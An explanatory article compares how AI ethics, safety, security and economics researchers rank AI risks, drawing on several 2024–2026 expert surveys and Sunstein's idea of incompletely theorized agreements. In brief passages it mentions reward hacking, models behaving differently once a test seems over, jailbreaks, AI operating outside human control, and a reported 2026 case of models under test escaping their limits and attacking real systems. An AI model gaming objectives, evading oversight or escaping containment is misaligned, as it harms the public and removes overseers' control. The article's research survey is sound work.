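# AI risks that several research fields rank highly, and proposals for shared agendas

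## Who ranks AI risks, and what would agreement between fields mean?

Shared AI risks are possible harms from artificial intelligence that researchers in several fields each count among the most serious. The fields are mainly AI ethics, AI safety, security research and economics. Their researchers disagree about much, including how capable AI will become and how soon, but five risks recur on their lists: the concentration of economic, political or military power in a few hands; unreliable AI in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids; manipulation; autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated; and the loss of paid work. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed joint research programmes and rules that build on this overlap. Critics suspect that the overlap is thin, or that some of its supporters merely find it convenient.

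Interest in the overlap grew out of a dispute in 2023, when prominent safety researchers signed public letters warning of catastrophe and a number of ethics researchers replied that such warnings drew attention and money away from people whom AI was already harming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) are among several researchers who have since tried to measure how much the safety and ethics literatures have in common. Their paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describes a continuing struggle over scarce funding and public attention.

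### The four fields

Researchers in AI ethics study the harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, exploitation and the lack of anyone to appeal to, and ask who should be held responsible. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as drawing on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Much of the field's evidence comes from systems already in use, including audits that compare error rates between groups, interviews with people whom a system has judged, court records, and the history of the institution that bought the software. Its two largest conferences, FAccT and AIES, both date from 2018. A typical question is whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

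AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing harm that their makers did not intend. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines much more intelligent than people could bring about human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into tasks that engineers could start working on. These included preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designer wanted, and keeping systems reliable in conditions unlike those of their training. The field relies on both experiments on current models and arguments about models that nobody has built yet, and outsiders tend to trust the experiments more. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively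 to it, and its newest work often appears as preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. A safety researcher might ask whether a model that behaves well under test will still do so once it can detect that the test is over.

Two different groups do security research. Computer scientists study how an adversary attacks an AI system or uses one to attack something else. National security analysts study how AI changes what states, terrorists and criminals can do to each other and to the public. Computer scientists consider a working attack the best evidence. A single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) proves that the safeguards can fail, though it doesn't show how many people will try to get past them. Analysts rely more on intelligence reporting, war games and historical precedent, and some of this evidence never becomes public. The computer scientists publish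 at security conferences, including one on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), while the analysts publish largely through think tanks and policy journals. Both would want to know what a small group with a stolen copy of a powerful model could do that it could not do before.

Economists ask who gains and who loses when AI makes some kinds of work cheaper, and how competition changes when a few firms own the technology that does this. They use payroll and census data, surveys of firms, experiments that give a tool to some workers and not others, and mathematical models where data do not yet exist. They circulate results as working papers, often long before a journal publishes them. A common starting point is "AI exposure", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines as the degree to which AI could affect an occupation,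 either by helping the people in it or by automating their tasks. Exposure does not necessarily mean job loss, so economists typically ask whether an employer will cut staff if software takes over half the tasks in a job, or whether the cheaper output will bring in enough new business to keep everyone busy.

These fields overlap, and many people work in two of them. Roytburg and Miller classified the researchers who wrote 6,442 conference papers by counting safety and ethics keywords in their work. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used words from both vocabularies. This overstates the overlap, because it counts a safety researcher with one paper on biased data the same as someone who has split a career between the fields. Only 9.5% of the papers mixed the two vocabularies, and most co-authorship stayed within one field. Security is even harder to separate. Roytburg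 and Miller treat AI security as related to AI safety but concerned with present-day systems, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew some of their safety papers from RAND, a think tank best known for its work on defence.

None of the fields has an official list of its concerns. A claim that economists or ethics researchers rank a risk highly rests on a survey, a count of publications or the statements of well-known members, and these can give different rankings. For example, researchers publish on what they can measure and get funding for, which may not be what worries them most.

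### Hazard, risk and priority

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The definition doesn't depend on how likely the harm is, so a chatbot giving medical advice is a hazard even if it has never hurt anyone. Risk does take likelihood into account, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

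That definition leaves open how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them, but the ranking can then depend heavily on the inputs. Suppose one hazard has a 50% chance of striking in a given year and would harm 1,000 people, which gives an expected harm of 500 people. A rarer hazard has a chance of one in 1,000 and would harm ten million, which gives 10,000, or twenty times as much. If a sceptic puts the rarer hazard's chance at one in 100,000 instead, its expected harm drops to 100 people and it ranks below the common one. Past cases can settle a dispute about the common hazard, but the rare one may have none, so people must judge whose reasoning about an unprecedented event is credible. Much of the disagreement between ethics and safety researchers is roughly of this kind.

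A priority is a hazard that deserves attention, money or legislation ahead of others. The size of the risk is one reason to prioritize it, but people also consider whether anything can be done, whether somebody else is already doing it, and whether the harm falls on those least able to protect themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh attribute the tensions between the fields partly to different views of how tractable the various risks are. Fields could therefore disagree about priorities even if they agreed completely about the risks. A high rank in a survey can also be hard to interpret, because an expert who puts manipulation first may think it is the most likely harm, the worst, or the one that a law passed this year could still prevent.

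### Priority, diagnosis and remedy

Agreement between fields can occur at three levels. Several fields have a shared priority when each ranks the same hazard near the top of its own list. They have a shared diagnosis if they also agree on what causes the hazard, and a shared remedy if they agree on what should be done about it.

Facial recognition in policing shows how fields can agree at one level and not at another. The AI Act uses the term "remote biometric identification" for systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Suppose a police force connects such a system to the cameras in a railway station. An ethics researcher may object to a surveillance tool that most affects the communities police already watch most closely. A safety researcher may see software that is less accurate in poor light, used by officers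 prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking its output enough. A security researcher worries that the database could be stolen, because people cannot change their faces the way they can change a password. An economist might point out that a false match harms the traveller whom the police wrongly stop, while the force that chose the system bears very little of that harm.

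All four researchers could rank police facial recognition as a serious concern, and a survey would show agreement, but they want different remedies. The safety researcher wants trials in realistic light and a second officer to check every match. The economist wants the police to pay compensation for errors, and the security researcher wants encryption and a short retention period. None of this satisfies the ethics researcher, who thinks greater accuracy makes the system worse in one respect, because it tracks people better. She wants a ban, and might want it to include searches of recorded footage, which the Act defines separately from real-time identification.

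Safety and ethics researchers first diverged over how to explain AI failures. In Roytburg and Miller's general account, safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers see it as the product of social and technical systems that perpetuate and enlarge old inequities. Fields can differ in this way even when they use the same word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "alignment" as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and its glossary adds that these might be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An engineer can treat the choice among them as a parameter to set later, but for many ethics researchers it is the main question.

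The same report is an example of agreement that does not extend to remedies. Its conclusion claims a high degree of convergence on core findings, for instance that current techniques for managing risk are improving but insufficient. It also says that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become and on whether existing safeguards will be adequate. The report does not recommend what governments should do, and a hundred experts probably could not have agreed on one that did.

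### Agreement without a shared theory

In practice, people often agree on a remedy without agreeing on the diagnosis. The ethics, safety and security researchers in the railway station could all vote for a two-year halt to the scheme, one because of surveillance, one because the software is unreliable and one because of the database.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) developed a theory of agreements like this one in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, which is about courts. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and much else, yet they have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Sunstein argued that they do this by agreeing on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, and leaving the deeper justification alone. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because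 they believe humans have obligations to nature, others because the species help keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine. They can support the same rule without settling which of them is right. Sunstein (1995) wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about particular cases. People who believe in racial equality disagree about affirmative action, and people who think murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Sunstein counted these agreements as incompletely theorized too, because they leave open what the principle requires, but he was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes. He contrasted that kind of agreement with the "overlapping consensus" of the philosopher John Rawls, who hoped that citizens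 with different outlooks could unite on abstract political principles. The practical drawback of agreeing on abstractions is that somebody has to decide what they mean in practice. Sunstein observed that legislators have been able to create large regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving the meaning to officials who had no part in the agreement. People can likewise agree to call for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI and leave others to decide what those words require.

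An incompletely theorized agreement also differs from a compromise. The reference entry *Compromise* defines a compromise as an agreement reached through mutual concessions, and the philosopher Wendt adds that the parties regard it as only second-best. The essay *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* gives the American Tax Reform Act of 1986 as a classic case, in which liberals accepted lower tax rates on top incomes in order to close loopholes that favoured the wealthy, and conservatives accepted the closures in order to get the lower rates. By contrast, someone who supports protecting endangered species in the hope of new medicines concedes nothing when a nature lover votes the same way. In AI policy, a compromise would be more like ethics researchers backing tests for catastrophic misuse, which they think overrated, in return for mandatory discrimination audits that safety researchers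 would not have asked for.

The distinction matters because agreements that require no sacrifice may be few and small. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* argues this about American politics, where nearly everyone agreed that the tax system needed reform, but the agreement broke down as soon as legislators had to negotiate specific terms. The paper argues that politicians who hold out for common ground neglect bargains that could improve matters, and so protect the status quo. Applied to AI, the argument suggests that even if all fields agree on a hazard, they may not produce a rule until some of them accept terms they dislike.

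*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy as a way for people concerned with near-term problems and people concerned with long-term ones to cooperate on urgent shared issues without giving up their separate goals. This is plausible, since Sunstein himself thought the idea might apply well beyond courts, but the case for it is weaker here because research communities can leave a disagreement open for decades, while a judge has to decide the case in front of her. Researchers usually have to settle on a text only when a legislature or a standards body is working on a draft. Their agreement may also be fragile, because one field's reasons for it can disappear while another's remain. If a supplier fixed the railway station's software so that it almost never made a false match, the safety researcher would have no further reason to support the halt, and the ethics researcher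 would have a stronger one.

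## Which risks do expert surveys place highest?

Surveys are the most direct evidence of which AI risks experts rank highly. Several appeared in 2026, but they covered different groups and questions. One team asked specialists in AI risk how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030. Others asked AI researchers about their worries about the technology, American security professionals about threats to their country, and forecasters about the likelihood and possible causes of a disaster.

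### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's answers and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, though 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most worked at universities or other research organizations, and only nine worked for a company building frontier AI, the most capable models at the time.

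The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts estimated how much harm AI would do in the five years to 2030. The scale had five levels (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic), and the researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democracy. Up to a million deaths counted as severe, and more than a million as catastrophic. Financial losses of up to $10 billion were severe, and those of $100 billion or more were catastrophic. Losses in between had no level, because the researchers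 raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after people who tested the questionnaire thought it too low. An authoritarian takeover counted as severe, and a worldwide collapse of democracy as catastrophic. A cyberattack that killed no one could therefore count as catastrophic if it caused at least $100 billion in losses.

Experts spread 100 percentage points across the five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5, and a risk's mean severity is the average level weighted by those points. Suppose an expert gives 10 points each to negligible and minor, 25 to substantial, 35 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The mean is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.75 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 3.45, which is close to the scores at the top of the ranking. A colleague who rules out catastrophe and splits the points evenly between substantial and severe arrives at 3.5. A risk can therefore rank high because experts fear a small chance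 of catastrophe, or because they are fairly sure the harm will be substantial or severe.

The experts made each estimate for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new protection against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so two experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

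These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

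The five are practically tied on severity, so their order means little. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI, whether with malware, biological weapons or autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what the systems themselves can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system acting against its makers' wishes. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon would fit both categories. "Power centralization" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "False information" means falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation is a separate category.

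The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. This doesn't mean that at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are probably correlated and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one. They describe the figures as summaries of belief that nobody has been able to check against real frequencies.

The experts expected mitigation to make all 24 risks less severe, but they still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk and above 10% for five. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. Environmental harm and unemployment are not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but they are among the five here because the experts expected ordinary precautions to reduce them relatively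 little. One expert wrote that power centralization is hard to reverse by technical means because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

The survey also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most from the whole list, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with loss of consensus reality, the worry that personalized falsehoods will leave people without a common set of facts. An even spread of choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so the top risk drew about twice its share, though nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this question but 20th by severity.

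The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible each is for dealing with it. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk. Affected stakeholders include people who are subject to an AI's decisions without using it, such as loan applicants. The experts assigned most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and little to affected stakeholders. They agreed most at the extremes of the scale. Where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", they met the researchers' test for consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

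One participant objected to holding developers responsible, comparing a general-purpose model to a knife and arguing that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up making blunt knives. Saeri and colleagues think it is normal that the people harmed are often not the ones who can prevent the harm, since airline passengers can't inspect engines. But in aviation, mandatory standards and liability law give manufacturers reasons to protect passengers, and the equivalents for AI are weak or missing.

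The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. Health care also scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI, because a medical error harms someone immediately.

### What AI researchers worry about

Earlier surveys mostly asked AI researchers for forecasts. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The best-known question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered one version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because some of them gave very large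 numbers. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a similar question, which mainly reflects who attends such events. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next round, in 2024.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction credits them with a privileged view of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Their team at University College London asked about worries instead. It emailed invitations to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The sample was much larger than the Delphi panel, but the response rate was only 7.6%. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77% worked at universities or research organizations. They answered in June and July 2024, so they may feel differently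 about the far more capable systems of 2026.

Asked to choose from a fixed list of ways AI might harm people's lives, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. These were also the top three among members of the British public who answered a similar question in 2023. Researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth, while the public was more concerned about worse customer service. Overall, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public.

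Another question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in several. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and poor public understanding of AI (5.4%). Bias (4.5%) and concentration of power (3.9%) ranked lower. One respondent feared massive unemployment because AI might replace white-collar jobs entirely.

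Only 3.4% of respondents wrote about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers and the media give the topic. But they counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) separately, and no worry was raised by much more than 10% of respondents. The low figure is good evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think of first, but weaker evidence of how serious they would consider it if asked.

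The answers also varied with researchers' gender and their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Women named bias more often than men did (8% against 4%). The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. Researchers who considered it inevitable named existential risk more often than those who did not (5% against 1%), and named hype less often (2% against 10%).

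False information also ranks high in other surveys. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares people who work with AI to the general public, lists it among the most pressing concerns and notes that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey had a similar result.

### Security professionals and forecasters

People who advise governments on security rank deliberate attack first by a wide margin. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports a survey of 111 practitioners and experts conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, in places such as the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The team recruited them through its professional networks and does not claim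 they are representative. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

Asked to rank the top three threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation and "narrative manipulation" followed with 51%. Two threats tied at 39%: security weaknesses in AI systems themselves, and people gradually handing over decisions to AI. The last of these is less of a traditional security concern, but the respondents took it seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%. They disagreed enormously about it, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. (They also answered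 questions about warfare, which belong with the evidence on autonomous weapons.)

Forecasters gave a different picture because they had to say what would cause a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents estimates collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. They estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

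Respondents most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, while transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This is the only one of these surveys in which unreliable AI in critical systems ranks highest. The threshold of 50 deaths probably partly explains this, since a failed power grid or hospital system could kill that many people without anyone intending harm.

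The institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the world's population die within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains little more than a capable assistant. The estimates rose to 1% and 10% for a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

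These are far lower than the Delphi estimates for 2030, mostly because the institute's threshold was more than 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues required only a loss of $100 billion. The difference may also reflect who was on the panels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried.

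The institute's panel also considered political power, but only the risk of democracies turning authoritarian. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

### Cyberattack and competition between developers

Cyberattack appears in some form near the top of every one of these rankings. Breaking into a computer system typically requires finding a flaw in its software, writing code that exploits the flaw, or tricking somebody into revealing a password. AI models have become good at writing and checking code, which helps attackers find and exploit flaws, and they can write convincing messages to trick people. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the Delphi study, told the journalist Burnham that cyberattack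 ranks high because AI is improving fastest in abilities that include coding and hacking, and because most modern infrastructure runs on software. He said people who could never hack before can now do some hacking, and those who already could may work faster.

The security professionals were most concerned about AI being used to find and exploit software flaws. Of those who rated particular cyber risks, 52% called this one critical, compared with 35% for AI-assisted trickery. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues closed the survey just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, in late July 2026, that models under test had escaped their limits and attacked real systems, so those disclosures could not have influenced the responses. Respondents also thought AI could help the government most in cybersecurity, since defenders can search for the same flaws and repair them, but they expected attackers to benefit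 first.

The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even $70 billion would fall short of the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe, although the $70 billion excludes crimes not reported to the FBI and most losses outside the United States.

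Competitive pressure is harder to picture than a harmful use of AI. Suppose two companies are about to release rival models, and each could spend another three months on safety tests. If both run the tests, neither gains an advantage, but if only one does, it loses customers to its rival. Each company is commercially better off skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both may release a less safe product than they would if each could trust the other to wait. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem because the developer pays for its own caution, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

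States face a similar choice. In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, officials wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Slattery told Burnham that competition is a risk that creates other risks. This may be why it scores so high on severity but is missing from the five most common personal concerns, since people tend to worry more about accidents than about the time pressure that leads to them.

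The Delphi panel thought fairly modest measures would help against this pressure. Under pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimate of the chance that it leads to catastrophe fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with high starting values had further to fall. That can't fully explain the drop, though, because power centralization started slightly higher, at 18%, and fell only to 11%.

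### The rankings side by side

None of these rankings shows economists' answers separately. The loss of paid work, the risk closest to their field, came fourth among the worries that AI researchers wrote down. The combined risk of inequality and unemployment was one of five that stayed above 10% in the Delphi study's more optimistic scenario. The table lists up to five of the highest-ranked risks in each survey, using the respondents' own categories.

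| Survey and question | Who answered, and when | Highest-placed risks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: expected severity by 2030 | 272 AI risk experts, September to November 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks (tied); power centralization; false information |
| Saeri and colleagues: top three concerns | The same experts | Weapons and cyberattacks; power centralization; disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (tied) |
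| O’Donovan and colleagues: fixed list of negative impacts | 4,260 AI researchers, June to July 2024 | Disinformation; use of data without consent; cybercrime; reduced social interaction |
| O’Donovan and colleagues: biggest worry, in their own words | 3,718 of the same researchers | Malicious use; misuse; misinformation; jobs; public understanding of AI |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: top three threats to US national security | 111 security practitioners and experts, April to July 2026 | Adversarial misuse; automated disinformation; security weaknesses in AI systems and people ceding decisions to AI (tied) |
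| Forecasting Research Institute: likely causes of a major harm event | AI experts and other forecasters, May to June 2026 | Errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks; military systems; transport accidents and deliberate weaponization |

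## Does a high overall rank show that every field ranks the risk highly?

A high overall rank does not show that every field ranks a risk highly. A pooled ranking averages the answers of everyone on a panel, so a risk can rank highly because panelists from all the fields take it seriously, or because panelists from one field rate it very highly and make up most of the panel. Readers can only tell these cases apart if the researchers publish each field's ranking separately. The Delphi study, the most detailed of the surveys, did not include separate rankings.

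### A worked example

Suppose four fields each rank five risks, A to E, from 1 (most serious) to 5 (least serious).

| Risk | Ethics | Safety | Security | Economics | Mean rank, fields weighted equally | Mean rank, panel 70% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 4.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
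| E | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With equal weights, A has the best mean rank. It is a shared priority because every field puts it second. B has the next-best mean, 2.75, but ethics researchers and economists put it first while safety researchers put it last. The fields also disagree about D. The worst rank that any field gives a risk is therefore more informative than the mean. That rank is 2 for A and 5 for both B and D.

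Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings of the same items agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Here, the risks' four ranks add up to 8, 11, 13, 12 and 16, with an average of 12. The squared distances from that average are 16, 1, 1, 0 and 16, which add up to 34. Complete agreement would give totals of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and squared distances adding up to 160. W is 34 divided by 160, or about 0.21. (In general, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of squared distances, m the number of fields and n the number of risks.) Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so these fields agree no more than would be expected by chance. A low W doesn't rule out a shared priority such as A, though, because W measures agreement across the whole list.

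If each field's rankings stay the same but safety researchers make up 70% of the panel and the other fields 10% each, D's mean rank becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.8. D then leads the overall ranking, although two of the four fields put it last, and B falls from second place to last.

### Who was on the panel

The published Delphi study doesn't show whether its panel was lopsided in this way. The demographic table in its supplement covers experts' region, employer, gender and the risks they said they knew about, but not their discipline. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions staff of AI safety institutes, risk managers in financial services, professors and government policymakers, any of whom could belong to several of the four fields.

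The risks that the experts said they knew about give a rough hint of their fields. Of the 272 experts, 125 said they knew about AI pursuing its own goals, 100 about unfair discrimination, and 66 about inequality and the quality of jobs. But the average expert claimed knowledge of more than eight risks, so these figures don't show which field each expert belongs to.

Recruitment could also have biased the panel. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database they had compiled and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or responded to outreach through professional networks. Nominations tend to bring in people who already talk to each other. The networks behind different surveys also overlap. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, first author of the national security survey, also co-authored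 the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors sat on its panel.

The mix of people on a panel matters because concern about catastrophe varies with background. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. Either way, adding safety researchers to a panel would probably push catastrophic risks up its ranking.

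Discussion doesn't necessarily remove such differences. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. An equally weighted average of the two figures would be about 10%, which matches neither group's estimate.

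### Different people rated each risk

The Delphi severity ranking is also limited because a different set of 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. Among the top five risks, 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities but only 68 rated competitive dynamics, and a specialist in discrimination may have rated neither.

This can make two risks score differently even if every expert considers them equally severe. Suppose half the experts are pessimists who would give every risk a 3.6, and the other half are optimists who would give every risk a 3.2. If pessimists make up 80% of those who rate one risk and 20% of those who rate another, the first scores 3.52 and the second 3.28. That gap of 0.24 is almost five times the gap between first and fifth place in the real ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects.

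The question about top three concerns comes closer to a common ranking because all 272 experts answered it. But weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with about 73 votes, which could all have come from a single field that made up a little over a quarter of the panel. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion rather than consensus.

### Broad and narrow categories

An ethics researcher could rank "weapons and cyberattacks" first because of autonomous drones, a safety researcher because of engineered viruses, and a security researcher because of malware. The category would come first in all three fields even if each researcher put the other two dangers near the bottom of the list. Saeri and colleagues knew that broad categories could hide such differences, but they thought a finer list would have been too much work for experts who already had to rate severity, vulnerability and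 responsibility over three rounds.

The University College London (UCL) survey of AI researchers has the opposite problem, because its team sorted the written answers into dozens of fairly narrow categories. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concentration of power (3.9%), inequality (3.8%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and the conduct of technology companies (2.1%) each rank well below malicious use (10.6%). Combined, they could reach 13% and come first, though the total would be lower if some answers fell into more than one category. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment could together reach 10.4%, about the same as malicious use.

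Even within a narrow category, people may mean different things. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, found that few respondents who worried about misuse described a particular case, so it was often unclear who would misuse AI or whether they would intend harm.

### Open questions and lists

About 3% of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk when asked for their one biggest worry. The AI Impacts survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave respondents scenarios instead, and many expressed high concern about several of them. These results are compatible because someone with several serious worries can name only one as the biggest. Similarly, risk A in the worked example would get no mentions if every field named only its first choice.

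A list also has a drawback, because a scenario may seem more plausible once a researcher has written it down. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts of framing its questions under the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported both the group and campaigns about existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its method, perhaps partly because her team's account of the 2022 round was terse. The source of the money doesn't show that the wording was biased. Randomly giving half the respondents the open question and half the list would better show how much the format matters.

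The question format could also change how far apart the fields appear. If safety researchers mention extinction without prompting, while ethics researchers call it serious only when asked, an open question would exaggerate the gap between them and a list would narrow it.

### Why overreliance ranks both eighth and 20th

Even within one panel, a risk's rank can depend heavily on the question asked. The Delphi experts placed overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own expertise may have stood out to them, or that they cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

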